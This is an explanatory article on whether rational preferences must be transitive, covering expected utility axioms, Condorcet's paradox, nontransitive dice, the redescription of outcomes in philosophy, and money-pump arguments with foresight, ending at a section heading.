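# Must rational preferences be transitive? Cyclic choice and the case for expected-utility agents

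## What are transitive and cyclic preferences, and why does expected utility theory need transitivity?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit what the agent wants and believes. Its basic notion is preference, an agent's comparison of two options. An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever the agent likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, the agent also likes A at least as much as C. They are cyclic if strict preferences run in a circle, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. A strong tradition, especially in economics, treats transitivity as a requirement of rationality, and expected utility theory, the orthodox account of choice under risk, includes it among its axioms. Philosophers and economists have argued since at least the 1950s over what, if anything, justifies the requirement.

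### Weak preference and the relations built from it

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book in defence of expected utility theory, works with cups of coffee that differ only in their sugar. Let A be a cup with one lump, B a cup with two and C a cup with three. A coffee drinker weakly prefers A to B, written A ≿ B, if A is at least as preferable to her as B. The other relations come from this one by definition:

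- Strict preference, A ≻ B: she weakly prefers A to B but does not weakly prefer B to A.
- Indifference, A ∼ B: she weakly prefers each to the other.
- Preferential gap, A ∥ B: she weakly prefers neither to the other.

Her preferences are complete if, for any two options, she weakly prefers at least one to the other. Completeness therefore rules out gaps.

Gaps and indifference are easy to confuse, because in both cases the drinker has no strict preference. A small bonus tells them apart. Suppose she has no strict preference between the one-lump cup and the three-lump cup, and the waiter puts a penny beside the one-lump cup. If she was indifferent, she will now prefer the one-lump cup, because any improvement is enough to break indifference. If she still has no preference, she had a gap. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more vivid example,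 in which someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may stay torn when a dollar bill is added to the egg.

How plausible completeness seems depends on what we mean by a preference. Some economists identify preferences with dispositions to choose, and since an agent always chooses something, its preferences automatically satisfy completeness. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person can pick one of two cups without having judged it at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a common compromise in which preferences may have gaps, as long as the agent could fill them in without violating any other requirement, particularly transitivity.

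Preferences are transitive if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z always imply X ≿ Z. Acyclicity is a weaker condition that rules out only chains of strict preferences that lead back to their starting point, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Transitive preferences are always acyclic, because transitivity of weak preference makes strict preference transitive too. If A ≻ B ≻ C, then A ≻ C, which excludes C ≻ A. Some writers also call a loop of weak preferences cyclic if even one of them is strict, whereas Gustafsson uses the word only for loops in which every preference is strict.

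### Four kinds of intransitive triple

Suppose that transitivity fails, so that X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z but not X ≿ Z. Then either the agent strictly prefers Z to X, or she has a preference gap, meaning that she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. If she strictly prefers Z to X, the three options form a cycle. Each of the other two links in the cycle is either a strict preference or an indifference, so the cycle can have one, two or three strict links. Together with the gap, this makes four kinds of failure. Coffee drinkers with slightly different preferences can illustrate all four.

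| Pattern | A drinker who has it | Complete? | Acyclic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A | Cannot taste a difference of one lump, and then takes less sugar for her health; can taste a difference of two lumps, and then goes for the sweeter cup | Yes | No |
| A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A | Has the same habits, except that between one lump and three the better taste exactly makes up for the extra sugar | Yes | Yes |
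| C ≻ A ∼ B ∼ C | Cares only about taste, likes it sweet, and cannot taste a difference of one lump | Yes | Yes |
| A ≻ B ≻ C ∥ A | Has the same health habit, but cannot weigh the taste of three lumps against the sugar in them | No | Yes |

The gap case in the table has strict preferences in its first two links; indifference in either place would break transitivity just as well.

The drinker who cares only about taste is the least strange of the four, because her values don't look odd and she just can't taste small differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) extends her case to a thousand cups, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste a single extra grain, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet still strictly prefer the unsweetened cup to the last one.

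Only the strict cycle violates acyclicity. An argument that rules out only strict cycles therefore doesn't establish transitivity, because it doesn't rule out the three other patterns. Gustafsson complains that writers on the subject often ignore the step from acyclicity to transitivity. His own argument for that step needs extra premises, including that rational preferences are complete.

### Why no numbers fit a cycle

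A utility function u assigns a number to every option. It represents an agent's preferences if u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≿ Y, so a strictly preferred option always gets a larger number. Suppose some u represents the preferences of the drinker with the strict cycle. Since A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, we have u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). But no number is larger than itself, so no utility function can represent her preferences.

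No utility function can represent the other patterns either. With A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A, u(A) would have to be both larger than u(C) and equal to it. For the drinker who cares only about taste, u(A), u(B) and u(C) would all have to be equal, yet u(C) would have to exceed u(A). Numbers can't represent a gap either, because for any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other.

On a finite set of options, a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they are complete and transitive. One such function scores each option by the number of options, itself included, to which the agent weakly prefers it. If X ≿ Y, then by transitivity every option that counts towards Y's score also counts towards X's, so X scores at least as high. If X ≻ Y, then X scores strictly higher, because X counts towards its own score but not Y's. Completeness ensures that the agent's preferences rank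 every pair. For a drinker who always wants more sugar, with C ≻ B ≻ A, C scores 3, B scores 2 and A scores 1. This scoring fails for the cyclic drinker, who weakly prefers A to A and B, B to B and C, and C to C and A. Every cup scores 2, which would represent indifference between all three, but she strictly prefers one cup in each pair.

### The expected utility formula and its axioms

Scores like these can rank sure options but not gambles. The drinker who always wants more sugar could just as well have scores of 100, 2 and 1 for three lumps, two lumps and one. Suppose she is offered a coin toss between the three-lump cup and the one-lump cup. The toss has an average score of 2 on the first set of scores, the same as the two-lump cup, and 50.5 on the second. Both sets put the cups in the same order, but only the second puts the toss above the two-lump cup.

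Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, solved this by using gambles to measure the distances. Suppose u(A) = 0 and u(C) = 1, and the drinker finds B exactly as good as a gamble with a three-in-four chance of C and otherwise A. Then u(B) = ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾, and the average utility of other gambles can be meaningfully compared with it. A fair coin toss between C and A is worth ½, so she would rather have B. A nine-in-ten chance of C, and otherwise A, is worth 0.9, so she would rather gamble. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so utilities of 1, 4 and 5 lead to the same choices as 0, ¾ and 1.

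In general, let p_X(o) be the probability that gamble X has outcome o. An agent's preferences conform to expected utility theory if there is a function u such that, for all gambles X and Y,

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o),

where each sum runs over all the possible outcomes. This also explains why the theory cannot do without transitivity. Each side of the inequality is a single number, and "at least as large as" is transitive among numbers. If X's sum is at least Y's, and Y's at least Z's, then X's is at least Z's. One intransitive triple, anywhere in the agent's preferences, is enough to rule out every candidate for u.

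Transitivity is necessary, then, but far from sufficient. Write XpZ for a gamble that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Gustafsson uses these four axioms:

- Completeness: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ.

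Independence means that mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into two options should not reverse or erase a preference between them. If the drinker prefers three lumps to two, she should also prefer a coin toss between three lumps and no coffee to one between two lumps and no coffee. Many people break the axiom when large sums are at stake. They prefer a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options.

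Continuity means that no option is so good or bad that its probability stops mattering. Someone violates it if they prefer two candy bars to one but would not accept any chance of sudden death, however small, to get the second bar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out that people who find this refusal sensible will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the small risk of being killed.

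According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences over gambles with finitely many possible outcomes satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function makes the formula true of them. The theorem is conditional, so it does not show that any agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, or that they should. Nor does the agent need to have the utilities in mind, since the function is built from the preferences and only summarises them. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, also states the standard result as a conditional, and adds that the agents it seems suited to describe are highly idealised, with infinitely precise degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, go further and deny that theorems of this type can justify the rule of maximising expected utility.

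### How transitive voters make a cycle

Cycles do not need a confused agent to produce them. Suppose three colleagues must agree on how much sugar goes into every cup, and that they rank the options like this:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each of them has complete and transitive preferences. Suppose they vote on the options two at a time. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each vote is decided two to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, now called Condorcet's paradox, in 1785.

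The majority's preferences form a cycle because a different pair of colleagues makes up the majority in each comparison. None of the colleagues has cyclic preferences. A person would have them if she adopted the majority's preferences as her own, like the dedicated democrat Gustafsson imagines, who prefers one option to another whenever most people do. A person who compares options on three criteria, and prefers whichever is better on at least two, will also have cyclic preferences if the criteria rank the options as the three colleagues do.

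### Coherence arguments, and three claims they serve

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is conditional, so anyone who wants to conclude that an agent should or will maximise expected utility has to argue for the axioms. The best-known attempts are coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent whose preferences violate an axiom will, in some possible situation, do worse by its own standards. For cyclic preferences, the usual situation is a money pump, a series of offers through which the agent pays for something it could have kept for free.

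In this literature, a strategy is worse by the agent's own lights if it is dominated, meaning that some other available strategy is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. *There are no coherence theorems* criticises writers on AI safety for citing the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its relatives as proof that agents who do not maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Dominated strategies do not appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Money-pump arguments do deal with them, but they rest on substantive assumptions about how agents choose, so they are arguments one can resist rather than theorems.

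People use coherence arguments to support at least three claims, which are easy to confuse. The normative claim, which Gustafsson makes, is that rationality requires transitive preferences. A survey showing that many people have intransitive preferences would not count against this claim, just as people's arithmetic mistakes don't count against the rules of addition.

The descriptive claim that all real agents have transitive preferences looks doubtful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, examples like the sugared cups can be used to show that actual people may have cyclic preferences, which leaves open whether an ideally rational agent could. The evidence is even less favorable to expected utility theory as a whole. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats it as a long-standing observation that typical individuals do not conform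 to the theory. Donald Davidson would have resisted the descriptive question in this form. He compared preference to length and held that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefers", as it is of "longer than". On his view, an apparent cycle suggests that the observer has misread the agent.

The predictive claim is that agents will become transitive as they become more capable. It matters mostly in discussions of advanced AI, where people want to know what such systems will be like, regardless of what rationality requires of them. A money pump argument does not establish this claim by itself, because it shows a loss in some possible situation, and an agent that never meets an exploiter loses nothing by having cyclic preferences. The forecast also requires that capable agents will face exploitative offers, or that their training will prepare them for such offers, and that they will respond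 by giving up the cycle rather than learning to turn down the trades.

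## If three players each beat another, is it irrational to back the winner every time?

Suppose that team B usually beats team A, team C usually beats team B, and team A usually beats team C. A bettor who has to take a side in each match backs B against A, C against B, and A against C, and he is willing to pay a little for the right to choose. He seems to prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, which is a cycle. A bookmaker might hope to charge him each time he goes around it. Yet backing the likelier winner is plainly sensible, so either some cyclic preferences are rational or the bettor's preferences aren't cyclic.

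A bettor who backs the winner every time does not have cyclic preferences. The players' results form a cycle, but his preferences are between bets, and a bet on B against A is different from a bet on B against C.

### What the bettor will pay

Say that the stronger side wins each match with probability 0.7, and that a ticket gains $1 if its team wins and loses $1 otherwise. With stakes this small, we can assume that the bettor cares only about his average winnings. The right side of a match is then worth 0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $1 = +$0.40 to him, and the wrong side −$0.40. He could hold any of six tickets:

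| Match | Right side | Wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | B, +$0.40 | A, −$0.40 |
| B against C | C, +$0.40 | B, −$0.40 |
| C against A | A, +$0.40 | C, −$0.40 |

These dollar values are a utility function, and they rank all six tickets without a cycle, with three tied at the top and three tied at the bottom. Each team has one ticket in each group, so how much the bettor likes B depends on whom B is playing.

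If he is stuck with the wrong side of a match, he will pay up to 80 cents to switch, because switching turns an expected loss of 40 cents into an expected gain of 40 cents. He comes out ahead on average at any fee under 40 cents. At 25 cents a match, he expects to make 15 cents each time, or 45 cents over the three matches. At 60 cents, he expects to lose 20 cents, which is still better than keeping the wrong side, but he would rather not bet if he is free to stay out. The sums would be the same for three matches between six unrelated teams.

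A money pump needs a series of trades that brings the agent back to where it started. Suppose a bookmaker tries to build one, and the bettor, who holds a ticket on A against B, pays to swap it for a ticket on B in the same match. The bookmaker next wants him to trade B for C, but C isn't playing in that match, so the bookmaker has to offer a ticket on C against B. Both tickets are worth 40 cents, so the bettor won't pay anything for the exchange. He would pay to switch to C if his ticket were on B against C. In general, the most he will pay for a trade is the value of the new ticket minus the value of the old one, and around any closed loop of trades these differences add up to zero.

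By contrast, a fan who collects team scarves does have cyclic preferences if, offered any two, he prefers the scarf of the team that usually wins when those two teams meet. B's scarf is the same object whether the alternative is A's or C's. If he takes each offer as it comes and pays 10 cents to swap A's scarf for B's, 10 more to swap that for C's, and 10 more to get A's back, he ends up with the scarf he started with and 30 cents poorer.

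The bettor and the collector would have identical lists of picks. The economist Amartya Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that, in general, nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Here, we would need to know what each man gets when he picks B.

### Dice that beat one another in a circle

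Circles of wins in sport can arise because teams improve or stagnate, players change clubs, or one side plays at home. Quanta Magazine (2024) uses a small game with sets of numbers to explain that arithmetic alone can also produce a circle, through what sports fans call match-ups. One set can be well suited to a particular opponent without being better overall.

Three dice are enough to see this. Each carries three numbers, and each number is on two faces:

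- Red: 2, 4, 9
- Green: 1, 6, 8
- Blue: 3, 5, 7

No number appears on two dice, so two different dice never tie. Any two dice have nine equally likely pairings of numbers. Red beats green in five of them, because its 9 beats all three of green's numbers and its 2 and 4 each beat green's 1. Green beats blue in five, because its 8 beats all three of blue's numbers and its 6 beats the 3 and the 5. Blue beats red in five, because its 5 and 7 each beat red's 2 and 4, and its 3 beats the 2. Each die therefore beats the next with probability 5/9, or about 0.56, even though the average throw of every die is 5.

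This is possible because a win depends only on which number is higher, not by how much. Against green, red wins five of the nine pairings, by an average of 3.2 points, and loses the other four by an average of 4. The margins cancel out (5 × 3.2 = 4 × 4) because the averages are equal, but red still wins more often than it loses.

A player's preferences should depend on how the game pays. If it pays $1 for each point thrown, every die is worth $5 on average, and a player who cares about average winnings is indifferent between them. If it pays $1 for beating a named rival die and costs $1 for losing to it, the better die is worth 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9 of a dollar, about 11 cents, and the worse one is worth −11 cents. A player holding the worse die would pay up to 22 cents to switch. In general, for a stake s and a win chance p, the better die is worth s(2p − 1), and switching to it is worth twice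 that. A player who picks after seeing the rival's choice can always take the die that beats it, so she should be willing to pay to pick second, but not for any particular colour.

None of these players has cyclic preferences, but Gustafsson mentions people who prefer one die to another whenever it is more likely to win. Suppose someone receives $1 a point, with no rival involved, and still prefers red to green, green to blue and blue to red because each is more likely to roll higher than the next. Her preferences form a cycle, but this doesn't settle whether it could be reasonable to prefer whichever lottery is more likely to pay more.

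### When the opponent is unknown

So far the chooser has known whom he is up against. Suppose instead that A, B and C are characters in a video game, with the same 0.7 win chances as the teams. A player has to pick a character before she knows which one her opponent will use. Her opponent may pick the same character as she does, which makes an even match. She thinks the opponent will be A, B or C with probabilities a, b and c, which add up to 1. Her chances of winning are then:

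- with A: 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.7c
- with B: 0.7a + 0.5b + 0.3c
- with C: 0.3a + 0.7b + 0.5c

Different beliefs give different results:

| Belief about the opponent (a, b, c) | Win chance with A | With B | With C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.46 | B ≻ A ≻ C |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.56 | C ≻ B ≻ A |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.52 | A ≻ C ≻ B |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A ∼ B ∼ C |

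Every ranking in the table is transitive, and would be under any beliefs, because fixing a, b and c gives each character a single number, and numbers can't be ordered in a circle. The same reasoning works for any number of characters and any table of win chances.

Rock, paper, scissors is the extreme case, since every match between different throws has a certain winner. In the online discussion *Can you give any example of three things that preference is not transitive over?*, one commenter proposed it as an example of cyclic preference, at least in cut-down versions where both players have the same two throws to choose from. Paper is the best choice when the throws are paper and rock, rock when they are rock and scissors, and scissors when they are scissors and paper. Another commenter replied that the full game has a best throw against any particular opponent. Against someone who plays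 rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, paper wins 10 percentage points more often than it loses, rock breaks even, and scissors loses 10 points more often than it wins. Against someone who plays all three equally often, the player has no preference at all, rather than a circular one. The cut-down versions are three separate games, and the value of throwing paper against someone who cannot throw scissors is no guide to its value against someone who can.

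The bettor's three choices likewise don't rest on a single set of beliefs about the opponent, because taking A means facing B and taking B means facing A. There is therefore no reason to expect his choices to yield one ranking of the teams. For the same reason, a rating that gives each team one number cannot reproduce all three results. His utility function can accommodate them because it gives a number to each bet rather than to each team.

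### When only the menu differs

The bettor's case is easy because the team he rejects still plays in the match, and the result determines his payout. In other cases the rejected option has no further effect, and all that remains is the fact that the agent turned it down.

Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, describes a case of this kind, using Bar-Hillel and Margalit's term "external cyclicity". A princess has to marry one of three princes and will get to choose between two of them. She decides to pick whichever would be likelier to beat the other in a boxing match. According to the records, A won all ten of his fights against B, B won all ten against C, and C won all ten against A. So she would choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Edward thinks her preferences are rational, given her criterion. But that criterion makes her case harder than the bettor's,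 because no fight will follow the wedding, and being married to A would seem to be the same whether she passed over B or C. Unless she minds having married the weaker of her two suitors, she is in the same position as the scarf collector.

The philosopher John Broome devised a better case, which Filipović (2024) sets out in full in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. He considers choosing Rome over the mountains cultured rather than cowardly.

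With three options, Maurice has a strict cycle: home ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home. His explanation makes sense, however, and it suggests that he sees four options. Staying at home after turning down Rome is merely pleasant, while staying at home after turning down the mountains is shameful. His preferences then run in a straight line:

home (having refused Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home (having refused the mountains).

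Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent these preferences. Philosophers call this move reindividuation: describing the outcomes more finely, so that one outcome becomes two. Filipović points out that cases like Maurice's are easy to make up, because they need only a consideration that applies in some pairings and not in others, as cowardice applies only when home is compared with the mountains. As with the three players, the result depends on the pairing, but here that is because different reasons apply in different pairings.

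Sen's examples involve manners. A guest likes cake but will not take the largest slice on the plate. Offered a small slice and a medium one, he takes the small one. When his host adds a large slice, he takes the medium one. He always takes the smaller slice from a pair, so his pairwise choices are transitive. But he violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that an agent who once picks x when y is available never pick y when x is available. The guest picked the small slice over the medium one, then picked the medium one while the small one was still on the plate.

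Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells a version with fruit in which the guest's choices form a cycle. The guest chooses one of two pieces and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and, to be polite, the small apple over the big one.

Both guests' choices make sense once we describe their options in more detail. The cake lover likes a medium slice best if a larger one remains, then a small slice if a larger one remains, and likes taking the largest slice on the plate least. This one ranking explains both of his choices. The fruit lover thinks it is fine to take the big apple and leave an orange, but greedy to take it and leave a small apple.

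### How redescription can make every choice consistent

But anyone with cyclic preferences can redescribe the outcomes in this way. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have bought Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Herb seems confused, yet if "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes, his preferences are transitive, just as Maurice's are.

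There is a recipe for doing this to any pattern of pairwise choices. Give every option a separate name for each alternative it might meet, so that three options become six. Each of the six figures in only one comparison, so no two comparisons ever share an option, and no chain of preferences can form, let alone a circle. Assign 1 to whatever the agent picks and 0 to whatever it leaves, and a utility function fits. With no limit on redescription, then, transitivity forbids nothing. (The objection that any behaviour whatever maximises some utility function is a close relative.)

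The bettor's table has the same form, with +$0.40 and −$0.40 in place of 1 and 0, so we cannot judge whether a redescription is legitimate by its form. The bettor's is legitimate because he wanted money all along, and that explains the difference between "B against A" and "B against C". Herb also wants money, but his two ways of owning Fiat shares bring the same return.

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome used the problem against a popular view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. An extreme Humean holds that no preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but holds that some combinations of them are irrational, including intransitive ones. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable. To keep the transitivity requirement from being empty, a moderate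 has to limit how options can be redescribed. But any such limit rules out some single preferences as irrational, such as a preference for one way of owning Fiat shares over another. The moderate must therefore either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

Mamou replies that Broome asks too much of decision theory. The theory starts from a description of the options and assumes that it includes everything the agent cares about. If the three-option description of Maurice's holiday is complete, his preferences are cyclic and irrational. If the four-option description is complete, they are fine. Maurice cannot claim that both are complete, but Mamou thinks the question of which one is falls outside decision theory. It belongs to a separate theory of how to represent decisions, which nobody has yet worked out. This may rescue the moderate Humean within decision theory, but Mamou admits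 that the same dispute could recur in the new theory. It also means we cannot show that anyone's preferences are cyclic until we know what they care about, which is close to Sen's conclusion.

### Two principles for telling outcomes apart

Broome's own solution is a principle of individuation by justifiers. A justifier is a difference between two outcomes that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Two outcomes count as different if and only if there is a justifier between them. Gustafsson instead proposes a principle of individuation by rational indifference. On his principle, two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between getting one for sure and getting the other for sure.

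These may sound like the same idea, and they usually give the same answer. They come apart only over preferential gaps.

| What rationality allows between two outcomes | Broome's principle | Gustafsson's principle |
|---|---|---|
| Only indifference | Same outcome | Same outcome |
| A preference, perhaps among other attitudes | Different outcomes | Different outcomes |
| Only a gap | Same outcome | Different outcomes |

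The last row is Gustafsson's reason for preferring his own version. If two outcomes were so unlike each other that a gap between them was rationally required, Broome's principle would still count them as one outcome. If Gustafsson is right that rational preferences are complete, there are no rational gaps and the two versions agree. But he argues against cycles before he argues for completeness, so he needs a principle that doesn't assume completeness.

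In the Rome case, whether Maurice's preferences are cyclic depends on whether he can rationally prefer the day at home on which he refused Rome to the day at home on which he refused the mountains. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, Broome thinks, that makes the day worse and gives Maurice a justifier. The two days are then different outcomes. Gustafsson's principle gives the same result, since rationality can't require indifference where it permits a preference. If refusing the mountains isn't cowardly, and rationality requires Maurice to be indifferent, both principles treat the two days as the same outcome and his preferences really are cyclic. The principles would disagree only if rationality allowed him a gap but no preference, and it is hard to see why it would.

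So neither principle settles the Rome case without a judgement about cowardice, and Broome would accept this, because it is his point against the Humeans. Such judgements are sometimes hard to make. In a variation that Filipović discusses, Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, it seems that we have to know whether it makes the day worse in a way that counts, which is what we wanted to learn from the principle. And if we accept silliness, it is harder to say why Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat instead of a Volkswagen shouldn't count too.

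Instead of merging the outcomes, Broome also allows us to list the two days at home separately and require Maurice to be indifferent between them unless there is a justifier. Broome regards this as essentially the same condition as his principle, and for someone who already accepts transitivity it is. But the choice affects what an argument against cycles can rule out. Suppose there is no justifier. If we merge the two days, Maurice has a strict cycle. If we keep them separate and he is indifferent between them, his preferences are home (having refused Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home (having refused the mountains) ∼ home (having refused Rome). Because one link in this loop is an indifference, an argument that applies only to strict cycles would not rule it out.

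James Dreier tried to avoid judgements about what matters by asking about the agent's other preferences. He would have Maurice imagine a choice he could never face, between going mountaineering and staying at home having refused Rome. If Maurice would rather stay at home in that case, he evidently cares about what he is turning down, and his preferences are rational. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or had noticed and didn't care, his preferences are irrational. Mamou's counterexample is Mauricette, who makes the same three choices. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city, and home to Rome because she gets homesick in Italy if she knows she could have stayed at home. What she turned down matters to her in Rome but not at home, so she may fail Dreier's test even though her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's. Dreier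 could extend the test to every such imaginary choice, but then people would have to examine a great many impossible options before they could call themselves rational. The extended test would also be too lenient for anyone who thinks Herb is irrational, since Herb's feelings about what he turns down are sincere.

These principles may also be incoherent. If rationality requires the coffee drinker who cares only about taste to be indifferent between cups she can't tell apart, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, yet one and three are different outcomes. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because the one-lump cup tastes different from the three-lump cup and the two-lump cup does not.

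Filipović concludes that every limit on redescription is either too permissive or unjustified. He would rather give up redescription, accept that Maurice's preferences are both intransitive and rational, and require transitivity only in some domains. That would spare us the argument over silliness, but we would then have to say which domains need transitivity, and this looks like the old question again. If Herb is irrational and Maurice isn't, then presumably investing requires transitivity and choosing holidays doesn't.

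The bettor isn't irrational on either side of this dispute, because the money he wins or loses is a justifier by anyone's standard. The dispute matters more for agents whose preferences seem to be really cyclic. Suppose such an agent has paid for something it could have kept for free. It could reply that "having A for a fee" and "having A for a fee when I could have had it for nothing" are different outcomes, and that it only ever preferred the first to B. Gustafsson maintains that this defence fails because rationality requires indifference between the two. But someone who thinks Maurice may care which holiday he refused can ask why an agent may not care which bargain it refused.

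## Can an agent with cyclic preferences be made to pay for what it could have kept?

Whether an agent can excuse a loss by redescribing it matters only if someone can inflict the loss in the first place. The example behind most later discussion comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration for it. A cynical department head offers a certain Mr. S. three jobs:

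- A: full professor, at $5,000
- B: associate professor, at $5,500
- C: assistant professor, at $6,000

Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C because in each case the extra prestige outweighs $500. But he prefers C to A because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. His preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, the same strict cycle as the coffee drinker's. The department head points out that Mr. S. prefers B to C and lets him swap C for B for $25. Mr. S. then pays another $25 to swap B for A. Finally, the department head offers him C again, since he prefers it to A. If Mr. S. pays another $25, he will be an assistant professor once more and $75 poorer.

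Davidson and colleagues' main objection was that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the three jobs, because whichever he takes, he will prefer another. The payments were a supplement to this objection, and Gustafsson doubts that they even meant to show Mr. S. paying for something he could have kept. But later writers read the story that way. The term "money pump" dates from 1965.

### Why looking ahead stops the standard pump

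Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, use a simpler version with a single fee. A− is the full professorship minus $1. Suppose $1 is too little to affect how Mr. S. ranks one job against another, so he prefers A− to B and C to A−. He starts with A. The department head offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A−, and stops as soon as Mr. S. refuses.

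If Mr. S. considers each offer as though it were the only one, he accepts all three. He ends up with A−, although he could have kept A by refusing the first swap. Making a plan may not help him. Suppose he considers every possible outcome, settles on B, and plans to swap twice and then stop. Once he has B, he can no longer get A for free, and he prefers A− to B, so he abandons the plan and pays.

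But it isn't irrational to lose money to someone who knows more than you do. The loss counts against Mr. S.'s preferences only if he knows the whole series of offers in advance. He can then reason by backward induction, predicting his later choices first and using those predictions to make his current choice. The table starts from the last offer.

| Offer | He ends up with, if he accepts | If he refuses | His choice |
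|---|---|---|---|
| B for A− | A− | B | Accept |
| C for B | A− | C | Refuse |
| A for C | C | A | Accept |

So Mr. S. swaps A for C and stops. He has paid nothing and prefers his new job to the one he started with.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, explains why this defence works against any pump that ends at the first refusal. An agent who correctly predicts his own choices knows where the first swap will lead, and he can keep what he has by refusing it, so he will accept only if he prefers the final result. If Mr. S. preferred A− to C, for instance, he would foresee trading all the way round to A−, so he would refuse the first swap and keep A.

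### An exploiter who repeats the offer

By the 1990s many philosophers thought that foresight fully protected agents against money pumps. Rabinowicz had argued for this himself, but in 1997 he found a pump that works against agents who look ahead. If Mr. S. refuses a swap, the department head offers it again at the next stage, and there are three stages. One swap gives Mr. S. C, two give him B, and three give him A−. The table again starts from the last stage.

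| Stage | He holds | He ends up with, if he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B, after two swaps | A− | B |
| 3 | C, after one swap | B | C |
| 3 | A, after no swaps | C | A |
| 2 | C, after one swap | A− | B |
| 2 | A, after no swaps | B | C |
| 1 | A | A− | B |

In every row Mr. S. prefers what he gets by accepting, so he makes all three swaps and pays $1 for the job he started with. Refusing no longer helps him, because he knows that he will accept every later offer. A refusal now would only leave him one step further back in the circle at the end, and he always prefers to be one step further on. Rabinowicz proves that the same happens with any number of options and rounds, as long as the fees never reverse a preference.

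The weak point in the backward induction argument for accepting the first swap is its assumption that Mr. S. would go on choosing rationally if he refused. But if refusing is irrational, doing so would give him some evidence that he doesn't always choose rationally. He might then reasonably stop trusting his later choices, and irrational choices might also become a habit.

Without that trust, Mr. S. could just as consistently make different predictions. Suppose he expects that if he refuses the first swap, he will choose sensibly from then on and end up with B. If he accepts it, he expects to blunder by refusing the next two offers and be left with C. He prefers B to C, so accepting the first swap would be irrational, and he predicts blunders only after that irrational choice. He therefore refuses, ends up with B and pays nothing.

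Rabinowicz replied in 2000 that this objection hardly matters in a short money pump, because someone who starts out confident of his own rationality can dismiss one or two lapses as isolated mistakes. That seems a reasonable account of how people think, but the argument is supposed to show what rationality requires, and it is hard to see why rationality should require anyone to keep trusting himself after he has chosen irrationally.

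### Paying at the first offer

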